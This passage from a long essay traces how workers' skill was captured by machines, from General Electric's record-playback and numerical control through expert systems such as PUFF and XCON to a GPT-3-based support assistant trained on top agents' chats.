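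Noble likens record-playback to the player piano, which could reproduce a particular pianist's performance. Numerical control was more like the Jacquard loom, whose punched cards someone had worked out in advance from a pattern on graph paper. (Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at General Electric, used the record-playback project in his first novel, *Player Piano*.)

Record-playback leaves the know-how with the machinist, who has to make a new tape for every new part or design change and can correct mistakes at the machine while recording. With numerical control, the programmer has to foresee every cut. The machinist's know-how gets onto the tape only if the programmer already has it or asks for it, and corrections go back through the programmer's office, which could be far from the factory. In 1956 the trade magazine Modern Machine Shop told readers that planners could send a copy of a tape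 over a phone line to a distant factory, which could start cutting the part at once.

But record-playback would not have protected machinists as a group. Holmes's boss, Harry Palmer, called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", meaning that General Electric's customers could hire lower-paid workers to run the tapes.

### General Electric after the 1946 strike

In January 1946, General Electric workers across the country went on strike for a raise of two dollars a day. In Schenectady, 15,000 gathered at the plant gates, and local clergy, lawyers and businessmen urged the company to settle. GE settled in March for a raise of 18½ cents an hour, and later acknowledged that the union had won. Lemuel Boulware, the vice president who later designed the company's tougher approach to unions, reportedly told managers that this "must never happen again."

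That November, *Fortune* magazine published "Machines Without Men", an article that helped inspire Holmes to start his project. Noble sees the strike as one reason management backed it. The timing fits, although Holmes and Peaslee were also looking for new uses for wartime electronics. They did not tell the union about the project, and they cut all the test parts themselves, although the company employed some of the most skilled machinists in the world. So when people at General Electric later said that record-playback left machinists in control, they were describing an expectation they had not tested.

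Few of the machine-tool builders and aircraft companies that saw the system wanted it. One visiting engineer asked for a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do." Earl Troup, who worked in the group linking General Electric's engineers and sales staff, told Noble that with record-playback "the control of the machine remains with the machinist." Numerical control gave it to management, he said, "and why shouldn't we have control over it?" A colleague, John Dutcher, recalled that Bethlehem Steel had asked for an automatic grinding machine because its operators produced "only eight finished rolls a day, no matter what."

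These statements are unusually frank, and they come from management's side. But Noble collected them about thirty years after the events, and the same people gave him other reasons. The system had about 200 electronic tubes, which made it look too complicated for a workshop. Recording and playback both introduced errors. Some of the most attractive features, such as recording slowly and playing back fast, did not work yet. General Electric dealt only with machine-tool builders, so the small shops that might have liked record-playback never heard of it.

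The closest thing to a direct test of Noble's argument came from Britain. In 1968 Erik Christenson, a consultant to the Trades Union Congress, studied automatic machines in use there and found six that worked by record-playback. Machinists kept control of the work and their old pay scale only on these machines and on those with other simple forms of manual programming. The result fits Noble's argument, though six machines is a small sample.

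### Air Force money and shapes beyond handwork

Numerical control began with John Parsons, a Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades. Parsons used a computer to calculate where to drill holes along a curve, and workers then filed the edge smooth. In 1949 he persuaded the Air Force to pay for a machine that would follow such calculations directly. He hired the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do much of the research, and in 1952 the laboratory demonstrated a milling machine. According to Noble, few of the laboratory's engineers had any machining experience.

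Manufacturers showed little interest at first, so the Air Force created a market. It paid to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories, and it paid the contractors to learn to use them. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on the technology. Machine-tool builders competed to meet the Air Force's performance targets and had little reason to keep prices down. The Air Force also pressed contractors to adopt APT, a programming language from MIT that could direct a cutter along five axes. APT required big computers and highly trained programmers, and small shops had neither.

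The Air Force had a practical reason for wanting such machines. ASME's *VAULT // 1958* (1958), a reprinted engineering article, explains that supersonic aircraft and missiles needed parts that were both strong and light. Manufacturers therefore wanted to cut whole sections in one piece instead of riveting or welding smaller pieces together. Some of the shapes required four or five axes of movement, and Noble accepts that no machinist could have cut them by hand for a machine to record. But he estimates that more than 90 percent of metalworking jobs were within a machinist's abilities.

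*Firms Begin Replacing Skilled Laborers with Automated Tools* (Hanna, 2023) gives a shortage of skilled machinists as a further reason for automating. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warned in 1947 that the supply was drying up. Noble argues that companies helped create the shortage by shortening or eliminating apprenticeships. Both may be true, and a company with too few machinists in 1950 would have wanted automation regardless of who caused the shortage.

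The Air Force's needs and money are enough to explain why companies developed numerical control, but they don't fully explain why nobody developed record-playback alongside it for ordinary parts. Managers' wish for control helps explain that, and it explains even more about how companies used the machines. When Noble asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why operators didn't write their own programs, they first said the operators wouldn't be able to. After he pointed out that the operators already read the tapes to spot errors, the managers admitted that they didn't want operators to write programs.

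### The Pilot Program at Lynn

Managers expected the operator of a numerically controlled machine to load the metal, press a button and unload the finished part. But castings varied, tools wore down and programs contained mistakes, so operators kept stepping in, often by turning override dials that changed the feed or speed set by the tape. They used the same dials to set their own pace, and in many shops Noble found every dial at 70 or 80 percent. Some managers had the machines programmed at 130 percent to compensate. Others locked the dials and then had trouble getting usable parts.

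This conflict was severe at General Electric's aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts. In 1965 the operators there won a higher pay rate after a four-week strike, but the company went on treating them as button-pushers. In response, some of them stopped making small repairs and trying to prevent smash-ups. By 1968 the department with the most advanced machines had the plant's highest scrap rate and its lowest productivity. A management team blamed the way the company had designed the jobs and proposed an experiment, the Pilot Program.

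The experiment began that fall with 21 operators on seven lathes. They had no foreman, took lunch when they liked and received a 10 percent bonus. They found faults in tapes and tools, helped planners correct their instructions and inspected their own work. From June 1970 they also scheduled the work and did the paperwork. The company gave them some classes on numerical control but did not teach them to write or edit programs, so the main source of control over the machines stayed in the office. In 1971 the company extended the experiment to all 60 or so operators in the area.

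Accounts differed on whether the experiment saved money. The union cited a net saving of $190,000, based on figures from the manager who ran the program. A General Motors executive who visited in 1972 reported less scrap and no grievances, but added that General Electric couldn't prove a saving because it had never recorded a proper baseline. General Electric said it saw no improvement in labor costs, quality or machine use. It measured machine use as the share of paid time the machine spent running under the tape, which made short batches look bad because they need more setup.

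In 1971 a manager at the company's head office raised a different worry, the "long-range implications for delegating management responsibilities to hourly employees", especially in a plant with a union. Operators in neighboring departments wanted to join, and union branches at other plants were asking about the program. In 1974 the company brought back the foremen and the fixed lunch breaks, and in 1975 it ended the program, telling the union that it "cannot manage this type of operation."

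Noble concludes that General Electric knowingly gave up profit to keep its power. Without a reliable baseline, nobody can show this, and one manager said the program cost $800,000 a year. The evidence that the company worried about losing control is much stronger, because its managers said so at the time. A former participant complained that the company had learned from the operators how to get the most out of the machines and then kept the gains for itself. After the operators had shared their know-how under one set of rules, the company could change those rules.

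### Skill in small shops and large ones

B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, replied to the journalist Fallows's 1984 review of Noble's *Forces of Production* in The New York Review of Books. Kuttner knew the book's argument from the review and from an earlier article by Noble, and thought it applied only to the big aerospace companies. He said he had never seen a shop adopt numerical control successfully without putting an experienced machinist in charge of it. In a small shop, the machinist both planned the cutting and ran the machine, an arrangement Kuttner called "the opposite of deskilling."

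Kuttner also claimed that about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines were in small shops. James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60 percent of the machines. Fallows accepted that Kuttner's description might become more typical as prices fell. He found Noble's history impressive but wasn't convinced by its implication that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

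Fallows was right to object to "inevitably", but Noble had made much the same point in 1979, when he reported that deskilling had mostly not happened as managers expected because they needed skilled people at the machines. The disagreement is easier to settle if we separate a job's skill from its authority. An operator at Lynn needed a machinist's judgment to save a part but had no right to change the program, while the machinist in Kuttner's shop had both the judgment and the right.

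Peter Downs, a machinist in St. Louis, wrote in *Technology and Productivity* (1981) that machine operators needed more skill with numerical control because they had to correct the machines so often. Setup workers perhaps needed less, and so did toolmakers, since the new machines used simpler fixtures to hold the metal. Downs thought all of them had lost bargaining power, because a company that had its tapes could run for months without programmers and train replacement operators in a few days. Such short training is hard to reconcile with operators needing more skill, though a company may accept many spoiled parts during a strike.

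In *Automation and skill* (1987), Paul Adler, who later studied NUMMI, reviewed research from several countries and concluded that effective automation generally enhances workers' skills instead of replacing them. The finding applies to companies that used the machines well, and Lynn shows that a company might not choose to do so.

Jobs can also disappear even as the remaining workers become more skilled. In *Automation After the Assembly Line*, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022) measured different industries' exposure to computerized machine tools. In a revised version, *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, they report that more exposed industries raised productivity between 1970 and 2010 but cut production jobs. Union members were shielded from the losses, which suggests that workers' bargaining position affected who lost their jobs, as Noble would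 have expected.

### Operators who edited programs in Norway

In the 1970s manufacturers began to build small computers into machine tools, so that operators could change programs or write new ones at the machine. Companies could still deny operators this control. According to Noble, one supplier advertised its controls to small shops as easy to program on the shop floor, while telling large companies that they could lock operators out. At Lynn, General Electric often locked the controls and allowed only supervisors and programmers to edit programs. If a program failed at night, after the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning.

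Noble compared Lynn with a state-owned weapons factory at Kongsberg, Norway, which he visited in 1978. The two plants were about the same size, made similar products and used the same types of machines. At Kongsberg, operators routinely edited the programs. They changed the order of the cuts, added or removed steps, and sometimes reorganized the whole program for safety, quality or convenience. When they were satisfied, they pressed a button to produce a corrected tape. A programmer approved it and stored it in the factory's library, so an operator's improvement became part of the standard that others would use.

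Every operator had training in programming, and most of the programmers had once been machinists. One programmer told Noble that he didn't mind operators changing his programs, because "the operator knows best." The machines at the two plants were too similar to explain why one company let operators edit programs and the other did not. Noble based his comparison on one sympathetic visit and his contacts with people involved, and he says that Kongsberg was unusual even for Norway.

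The arrangement grew out of a 1971 decision by the Norwegian Iron and Metalworkers' Union. The union expected employers to bring in computers for scheduling and stock control as well as machining, and it did not want to depend on management to explain them. It hired the government-run Norwegian Computing Center to study the technology without management taking part. The project produced textbooks for shop stewards and a new post, the data shop steward, whose job was to examine each new system before the company installed it.

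The union then negotiated data agreements with individual companies and with the national employers' federation, which gave it a right to take part in decisions about technology. At Kongsberg the data shop steward, a former assembly worker, checked new systems for features that would let managers measure individual workers, and almost always found them. The union also appointed a second person to keep the steward from becoming a technician who had lost touch with the shop floor. Unlike the Watertown molders, who discovered what their standard contained only when a man arrived with a stopwatch, the Norwegian union wanted to know what a system contained before anyone used it, while there was still time to change it.

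### From one tape to a trained model

Record-playback and training a model by imitation both begin with a machine recording a skilled person at work. A record-playback tape could reproduce only one part, so an employer who wanted a different part had to go back to a machinist. But a model trained on many recordings can handle cases that nobody recorded, if they are similar enough to its training data. Employers may therefore be able to do the next job without the workers who supplied the recordings, whether those were of a lathe or of an office worker's screen and keystrokes.

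A machinist could correct a tape by finding the faulty section and redoing it. Workers can't correct a trained model this way, because it blends each person's recordings with everyone else's and no part of it corresponds to one person. A worker who notices a mistake can supply a better example, but someone else decides whether to retrain the model on it.

Even with record-playback, making the tape did not give a machinist any right to it. An employer could keep the tape and hire someone cheaper to play it. Operators at Kongsberg controlled programs often written by other people, because the operators had the training to change them, access to the controls and a strong union.

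## Expert systems built from interviews with specialists

At Kongsberg most of the programmers had once been machinists, so they could draw on their own experience when writing programs. The people who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s usually had to ask specialists. An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task, such as diagnosing lung disease or checking an order for a computer. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, called the people who built these systems knowledge engineers.

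### Writing rules for a lung test

*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes PUFF, a system Feigenbaum's group built with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. The patient breathes into a tube, an instrument measures the flow and volume of the air, and PUFF interprets the measurements. To build it, the engineers worked through 100 cases with a specialist in lung physiology. They wrote what they learned as if-then rules, ran the program on more cases and showed the specialist the results. Some of the wrong diagnoses followed logically from the rules, which surprised or frustrated the specialist. The engineers then changed the rules and tried again.

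They ended up with 55 rules, none of which appeared in any medical textbook. In plain words, one of them reads:

- If the patient's airways are at least mildly obstructed,
- and the lungs are at least mildly impaired in passing gas to the blood,
- and total lung capacity is at least 110 percent of the predicted figure,
- and the share of air left after breathing out is at least 10 points above prediction,
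- then there is strong evidence (0.9 on a scale up to 1) that the obstruction is emphysema.

A patient with a lung capacity of 109 percent fails the third condition, so this rule contributes nothing to the diagnosis, though another rule may still point to emphysema. But suppose the patient has had part of a lung removed, which lowers the capacity, and nobody considered such patients when writing the rules. PUFF can't work out from the anatomy that the 110 percent threshold no longer makes sense. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, note that MYCIN, the Stanford system for infections whose reasoning program PUFF borrowed, had no model of how diseases cause symptoms. They add that the rules in such systems often don't specify their limits.

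The borrowed program also decided how to combine evidence. If two rules support the same conclusion with certainties *a* and *b*, the combined certainty is

a + b(1 − a)

In one printout, two measurements each supported "moderately severe" obstruction at 0.7, which combine to give 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.91. A third supported "severe" at 0.9, so "moderately severe" scored 0.01 higher. The formula counts the two measurements as separate evidence, although both describe how the same patient breathes out. The lung specialist could correct the rules, but the formula came from the engineers.

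The group tested PUFF on 150 new cases. The program's interpretations agreed with the expert's in roughly 90 to 100 percent of them, depending on the disease and on how close a match the group required. This is good evidence that the engineers had captured the expert's judgment, though it doesn't show that the judgment was right.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum described acquiring a specialist's knowledge as the bottleneck in building useful systems. Much of that knowledge consisted of "good guesses" and "good practice" that specialists had never written down. Like Polanyi, Feigenbaum thought specialists could not simply recite this knowledge, but he was more optimistic about getting it out of them. He thought a second person could uncover it by careful analysis, provided the specialist was working on many specific problems at the time. In Collins's terms, he treated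 most of it as relational.

The engineers needed so many cases because a specialist asked for all the rules would leave some out, but might recognize a missing one after seeing a bad diagnosis. Specialists' time and trained knowledge engineers were both scarce. PUFF took less than 50 hours with the expert and less than 20 person-weeks of the engineers' time, but its task was narrow and the engineers already had a reasoning program to put the rules into.

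Feigenbaum's group also tried to get around the bottleneck with META-DENDRAL, a program that worked out rules for how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, an instrument chemists use to identify substances. The program learned from measurements of molecules whose structure chemists already knew. In some tests it reproduced rules the group had earlier obtained from experts, and it found new ones for a family of molecules that chemists had not fully worked out. Experts judged the new rules excellent. So a program could learn from data and still produce rules that people could read. It helped that chemists had reliable answers for the program to learn from, which many employers did not have for their workers' decisions.

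### How XCON grew

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from hundreds of parts for its VAX computers, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. A typical machine had about 90 components. Employees called technical editors checked that each order was complete and drew diagrams showing assembly workers where each part went. DEC tried three times to automate this task before turning to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who began work in December 1978. He called his program R1, and DEC later renamed it XCON.

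As McDermott recounts in *The Formative Years*, he began with two configuration manuals and an engineer's breakdown of the task. In about three person-months he wrote a prototype that could handle simple orders. Experts at DEC then reviewed its answers to harder ones. Discussing one mistake usually revealed several other pieces of knowledge the program lacked. By September 1979 the rule base had tripled, which surprised McDermott. The program needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task.

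Six experts then checked R1's configurations for 50 recent orders, spending about an hour on most of them, and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. They recommended that DEC start using the program. People expected that it would soon get at least 90 percent of orders right, but from May to December 1980 its users filed problem reports on about 40 percent. McDermott concluded that R1 had been a very inexperienced configurer when it passed the test, because it had met only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

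The program kept growing. The 1979 and 1980 counts below come from McDermott, the next two from *R1 And Beyond* by Stephen Polit of DEC, and the 1986 count from Bobrow and colleagues. The last comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987).

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | After corrections by DEC's experts |
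| June 1980 | 500 | After a rewrite that removed redundant rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use in all of DEC's U.S. assembly plants |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | DEC takes over upkeep from Carnegie Mellon |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Covers all VAX-11 models made in the U.S. |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Also covers the older, more complicated PDP-11 family |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules change every year |

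Half of 6,200 rules a year is about 60 rules a week. Bobrow and colleagues found that almost half of the rules added since the first version refined what the program already did. About 35 percent dealt with new types of computer, and about 15 percent extended the task itself to jobs such as laying out cables. DEC therefore had to keep revising the rules both because they had been incomplete from the start and because it kept changing its products, which would have made even a perfect set of rules from 1979 out of date.

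DEC planned a group of 12 people to do this work. Three collected data on components, five wrote and repaired rules, three oversaw how the rest of the company used the program, and one managed the group. Most of them were not AI specialists. The rule writers needed about three months to learn the programming language, and the group needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Polit thought upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and warned that a system that nobody updates "will quickly become obsolete."

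The technical editor who had configured the VAX-11/780 became R1's "supervisor", checking its diagrams before they went to the assembly workers. These editors could spot problems but did not change the rules themselves. They filled in a form, and an engineer in the maintenance group decided whether there was a real problem and who should fix it. The engineer judged that about a fifth of the reports came from confusion on the part of the person reporting.

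Bobrow and colleagues write that editors became more productive and more satisfied because XCON took over the repetitive orders and left them the interesting ones, but they offer no survey or figures on satisfaction. They also report that XCON configured machines in a more consistent style than the editors had, and that DEC adjusted the factory to suit. Once the factory depended on that style, an editor who preferred a different layout would have had to argue against the factory's setup as well as the program's rule.

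### Campbell Soup's retiring expert

In 1985 the Campbell Soup Company acquired an expert system for cooking its products. One of the system's sources was Aldo Cimino, who was retiring after 44 years. Oravec writes in *Canning Knowledge* that the company reportedly meant the system to replace Cimino, instead of having him train apprentices. The press liked such stories, and Oravec writes that talk of "canned experts" encouraged much of the early work on expert systems.

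At DEC the supervisor could compare each new diagram with what a good editor would have done, but Campbell's plan removed the person best placed to make that comparison. A company can keep a retired expert's rules indefinitely, but if it buys a new cooker or changes a recipe, somebody has to know which rules no longer apply. An apprentice might have learned enough from Cimino to tell. Without an apprentice, Campbell's would have to call Cimino back or rely on plant staff who had learned this some other way.

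One specialist may also not have all the knowledge a system needs. Bobrow and colleagues report that when Xerox built Pride, a system for designing the parts of a copier that move the paper, it found that its engineers specialized in different technologies. Some could produce a plausible design but could not analyze whether it would work, while others mainly analyzed their colleagues' designs. Xerox therefore used two consulting experts, and it built Pride as an assistant because it expected that the program would always lack some design knowledge. When Pride's suggestions failed to fix a design, it prompted the engineer for guidance. Because the engineers continued to design, they retained the skill they needed to correct Pride.

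Feigenbaum suggested that when experts have to agree on the rules for a program, their agreement may be worth more than the program. That benefit is hard to get from a single expert who is about to leave.

### What knowledge engineers left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe spent years doing fieldwork among people who built expert systems. *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) reports that by "work" they mostly meant designing and writing programs. They tended to leave out meetings, email and looking after the computers, which also took up their time. Their view of knowledge was similarly narrow. They treated it as something stable in an individual's head that the person could state as rules. A social scientist would expect much knowledge to be tacit, or to depend on how people work together.

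Forsythe connected these omissions to a weakness the engineers recognized. They said an expert system could "fall off the knowledge cliff", meaning that it did well on familiar cases and then failed abruptly on one outside its rules. The engineers saw this as a technical problem, but Forsythe argued that it also came from their unstated assumptions, because people who overlook much of their own work are likely to overlook the same kinds of work when they interview a specialist.

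This argument rests on observation and does not prove that any particular system failed for this reason, but McDermott's account of R1 fits it well. About a fifth of the orders that reached the assembly plant were incomplete. DEC's managers had wanted a program that would add the missing parts, so R1 added them. In July 1980 a manager at the plant complained that this made the program less useful. When an order was incomplete, the plant built what it could and asked the customer what to do about the rest, so it could not use a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. R1's rules covered how components fit together but not this practice of contacting the customer. The complaint shocked McDermott, since adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1.

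The story also supports the engineers. After the manager complained, McDermott and two DEC employees fixed the problem with less than one person-month of work. They added about 50 rules that made R1 configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out the components that depended on missing parts. The old rules needed almost no changes.

In his course paper *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Daniel Roy objects that Forsythe focused too narrowly on the engineers. He points out that any formal way of representing knowledge requires decisions about what exists and how to reason about it, and that these decisions bias the conclusions. PUFF's rules, for example, could use instrument measurements and information in patient records, but a doctor's impression of the patient had no effect unless someone put it in one of those forms. More careful interviews would not have removed that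 limit, though they might have shown the engineers what they were missing.

### Readable rules and trained weights

Knowledge engineers thought writing rules down would make a system easier to control. In *Knowledge Based Systems* (1985), a set of slides, Reid Smith advised builders to choose a representation as "transparent as possible" and to use terms familiar to specialists. Feigenbaum argued that a system must be able to explain what it is doing, because otherwise "the question arises of who is in control".

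When MYCIN asked a doctor whether a patient had caught an infection in the hospital, the doctor could type "why" to see the rule it was trying to use and the facts it had already established. The doctor could then type "how" to see where one of those facts came from. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, let an expert who disagreed with a diagnosis trace the reasoning back to the step that looked wrong, change the rule or add a new one, and run the case again.

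When a user asked MYCIN "why", it displayed the rule it was using. A trained model usually has no such rule to display, only its parameters (weights). A large language model can give reasons for its answer, but it generates them like any other text, and they may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

But rules that are easy to read one at a time can be hard to follow together. The language behind R1 checked every rule at each step, and when two applied, it generally chose the more specific one. This made exceptions easy to add, but a new rule could override an old one without changing its text, so someone who read only the old rule would not know when it had stopped applying. McDermott found that adding knowledge bit by bit made the rule base convoluted, and the 1980 rewrite was partly an attempt to make the knowledge in R1 clear. Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 XCON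 still performed satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, and that DEC was writing its successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

XCON's rules are therefore more like trained weights than PUFF's are. In both XCON and a large model, someone who corrects one error has to test many other cases to find out what else has changed. Rules are still easier for a specialist to challenge. A doctor who thinks PUFF's threshold of 110 percent is too high can point to the number, explain why and propose another. To challenge a trained model, the doctor would first have to collect enough cases the model got wrong to show a pattern, and would have to know the right diagnoses without the model's help.

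## A customer support assistant trained on the best agents

The specialists behind PUFF and XCON had to explain their reasoning to an engineer. Customer support agents can pass on their know-how without an interview, because companies already keep a record of every chat. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied an AI assistant that learned from such records. They compared agents who had the assistant with those who did not, using data on 5,172 agents and about 3 million chats.

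### How the company trained and introduced the assistant

The agents worked for a large company that sells business software to small firms in the United States, or for its subcontractors. Most were in the Philippines. They answered technical questions by text chat, and a typical session took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. In this kind of work, the best agents tend to ask more questions before they offer a solution, so they don't waste time solving the wrong problem.

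A separate AI company built the assistant on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It trained the model further on past chats, labeled with outcomes such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long the chat took. It also gave extra weight to chats by top performers. In terms of the training formula given earlier for the brewery, this amounts to multiplying each error by a weight *w*:

w₁L(f(x₁), y₁) + w₂L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + wₙL(f(xₙ), yₙ)

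Here x is the conversation so far and y is what the agent wrote next. For example, if top performers' chats had a weight of 3 and all others a weight of 1, training would penalize the model as much for failing to predict one top agent's reply as for failing to predict three replies from other agents. Weighting makes the model less likely to pick up weaker agents' bad habits, provided the company's performance measures correctly identify the best agents. The AI company also trained the model to favor replies that showed empathy and to avoid unprofessional language.

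During a chat, only the agent saw the assistant's suggested replies and links to the company's technical documents. The assistant suggested "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", for example, because the model had linked such phrases to good outcomes. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. The assistant made no suggestions on topics with too little training data.

After a pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020, the company introduced the assistant mainly during that fall and winter. Agents had to take a three-hour online class first, and only two people taught it. Managers also sent members of the same team to different classes to avoid disrupting service. The average team therefore had the assistant for only 5 percent of its agents in October 2020 and for 70 percent by January 2021. The economists used this staggered rollout to estimate the assistant's effect:

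yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + βAIᵢₜ + γXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here y is the number of problems that agent *i* resolved per hour in month *t*, and AI is 1 if the agent had the assistant that month and 0 if not. β is the effect of the assistant. The other terms account for anything that affected everyone in that month, such as tax season (δ), the agent's usual performance (α), the agent's experience (X) and chance (ε). These controls matter because the agents who got the assistant were already more productive than those who never did. Controlling for individual agents and their experience lowers the estimated gain from 24 percent to 15 percent.

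### Gains for novices and losses for the best agents

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by an index of speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction, and estimated the assistant's effect on each fifth of the ranking. They also estimated its effect on groups of agents with different lengths of experience.

| Agents | Problems resolved per hour | Quality (share solved, customer satisfaction) |
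|---|---|---|
| All | Up 15 percent, from 1.97 | Little change |
| Least skilled fifth | Up 36 percent | Improved |
| Most skilled fifth | No significant change | Small declines |
| Less than a month in the job | Up by 0.7 | Improved |
| More than a year in the job | No effect | Small declines |

Novices also improved faster. After two months, agents who had the assistant from their first day were resolving 2.5 problems an hour. Agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

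The economists suggest that the assistant distracted the best agents, or led them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Another possible explanation is that agents at the top of a ranking have often had a lucky few months and tend to slip back afterwards. The economists checked for this and found that the strongest third of agents, like the others, went on to resolve more problems per hour. But that check measured productivity, not the small declines in quality.

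A randomized trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, provides evidence that the assistant was the cause (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave about half of 5,940 support agents, all in their first year on the job, an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Among the fifth of agents with the lowest customer ratings beforehand, access to the assistant raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. Among the top fifth, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points, and slightly more customers came back within three days with the same problem. The researchers compared these agents with equally rated agents who had no assistant, so the drop can't be explained by the top agents having been lucky in their earlier ratings.

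Overreliance doesn't obviously explain the decline either, because the top agents used a suggestion in only 18 percent of their chats, compared with 39 percent for the bottom group. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted how top agents juggled several chats at once. With it, these agents spent more time away in other chats and kept customers waiting longer. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the decline. The "top" agents were also only the best of a group that had been in the job for about four months on average.

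### What the agents learned

Brynjolfsson and colleagues wanted to know whether the assistant had spread the best agents' know-how or had only typed for everyone else. They first compared what agents wrote. Software turned each agent's text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the economists measured how closely two such lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

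A similarity of 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Without the assistant, the similarity between high-skilled and low-skilled agents' writing stayed at about 0.55. With it, the similarity rose to 0.61. A top agent's own writing from before and after the assistant arrived had a similarity of 0.67, so the rise closed about half the gap between 0.55 and 0.67. Most of the change was in the less skilled agents' writing.

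The economists call this evidence only suggestive, because what agents write also depends on what customers ask. Agents who send the same suggestions will also sound alike, even if they have learned nothing. The assistant also made agents' English more fluent, especially in the Philippines, so some of the convergence may be in wording rather than in how they solve problems.

The assistant shortened chats about payroll and account access, which made up half the total, by about 10 percent, and chats on moderately rare topics by 14 percent. When the economists took account of how common a topic was overall, agents saved the most time on the problems they had personally seen least. This fits the idea that the assistant gave each agent the benefit of colleagues' experience. A novice who had never dealt with, say, a court order to deduct child support from an employee's wages could get suggestions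 based on chats by agents who had.

The best evidence that agents learned from the assistant comes from periods when it stopped working. On September 10, 2020, for example, a software engineer ran a test that crashed the system, and the share of chats with no suggestions rose from the usual 30 to 40 percent to almost 100 percent. During outages, agents still finished chats roughly 15 to 25 percent faster than they had before they got the assistant. If they had only come to depend on it, they should have slowed to their old pace, or to an even slower one if their own skills had decayed.

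After one month with the assistant, agents were not much faster during an outage than they had been before they got it, but after three months they were. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start showed this gain. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions had just as many months of experience, so practice on the job probably doesn't fully explain it. The economists think agents learned by trying suggestions and seeing how customers reacted, but people who take advice readily may also learn faster.

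The size of the effect is doubtful. Chats were 10 to 15 percent shorter when the assistant was working, but the estimates, taken literally, mean that agents saved even more time when it was down. Outages were rare, and the chats during them may have been unusual. The economists also knew only how long these chats lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem.

The result also comes from agents who still did much of the work themselves. The assistant often had nothing to suggest, and agents followed only 38 percent of its suggestions on average, so they got plenty of practice without it. A system that wrote nearly every reply would remove that practice, and outages of a few hours cannot show whether skill would then decline over several years. Still, most research on AI and productivity measures workers only while they have the tool, and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) singles out the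 outage test as an exception.

### What the top agents got in return

The software company held the chats, and the AI company turned them into a model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention no payment or credit for the agents whose replies counted most in training, but they suggest that companies may need to start rewarding people for contributing. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) note in *Labor as Capital* that AI companies often ask a client for recordings of its top performers. Those recordings can weaken the workers' position in later pay negotiations.

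The assistant could even have reduced top agents' pay. Managers estimated that 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's take-home pay came from bonuses for meeting targets, such as the number of chats per hour. They thought the assistant had probably increased some bonuses, but warned that companies commonly raise a target when too many people meet it. A top agent who had not become any faster could then lose money because novices had caught up by using an assistant trained on that agent's own replies. The economists had no data on individual pay, so they could not check whether this happened.

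Other agents clearly benefited. Customers wrote more politely to agents who had the assistant, and the share of chats in which a customer asked for a manager fell by about a quarter. Agents in their first six months also seemed less likely to quit, though the economists are less sure of this result. How customers treated agents improved least for the top agents.

### Who decides what a good chat is

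The software company judged agents by how fast they finished chats, how many problems they solved and how customers answered a survey. Measures like these determined who counted as a top performer, and so whose replies the model learned from most. The AI company chose how much extra weight to give those replies and what tone to train the model toward. The agents influenced the standard only through how they handled their own chats.

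The agents could ignore a suggestion, and usually did, but this discretion applied only to one chat at a time. An agent who believed that ten more minutes of questions would save the customer a second call could ask them, but could not change a label that counted a long chat as worse. At Kongsberg, an operator's improved program went into the factory's library once a programmer had approved it. A support agent's better reply might also reach later versions of the model, but only if the chat happened to score well on the company's measures, and the agent would probably never find out.

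Whether the assistant in the Alibaba trial improved support depends on the measure. On average, it slightly raised customers' ratings, but it had no effect on how many customers came back within three days with the same problem. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's operating procedures fix what agents are authorized to do, and those procedures had not changed. The assistant could help an agent explain the available solutions sooner and more pleasantly, but it could not give the agent new ones.

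### Where new examples would come from

Agents at the software company followed more of the suggestions over time. The third of agents who initially followed them least started at under 20 percent and increased that rate by more than half within five months. The most skilled agents increased their rate as quickly as the others, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work.

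The company kept using top agents' chats to train the assistant. When a top agent sends a suggested reply, the chat records an expert's choice, but the model wrote the words. If this happens in most chats, the next version will learn largely from the last version's output, which will get extra weight because a top performer sent it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions may then be worse at solving new problems.

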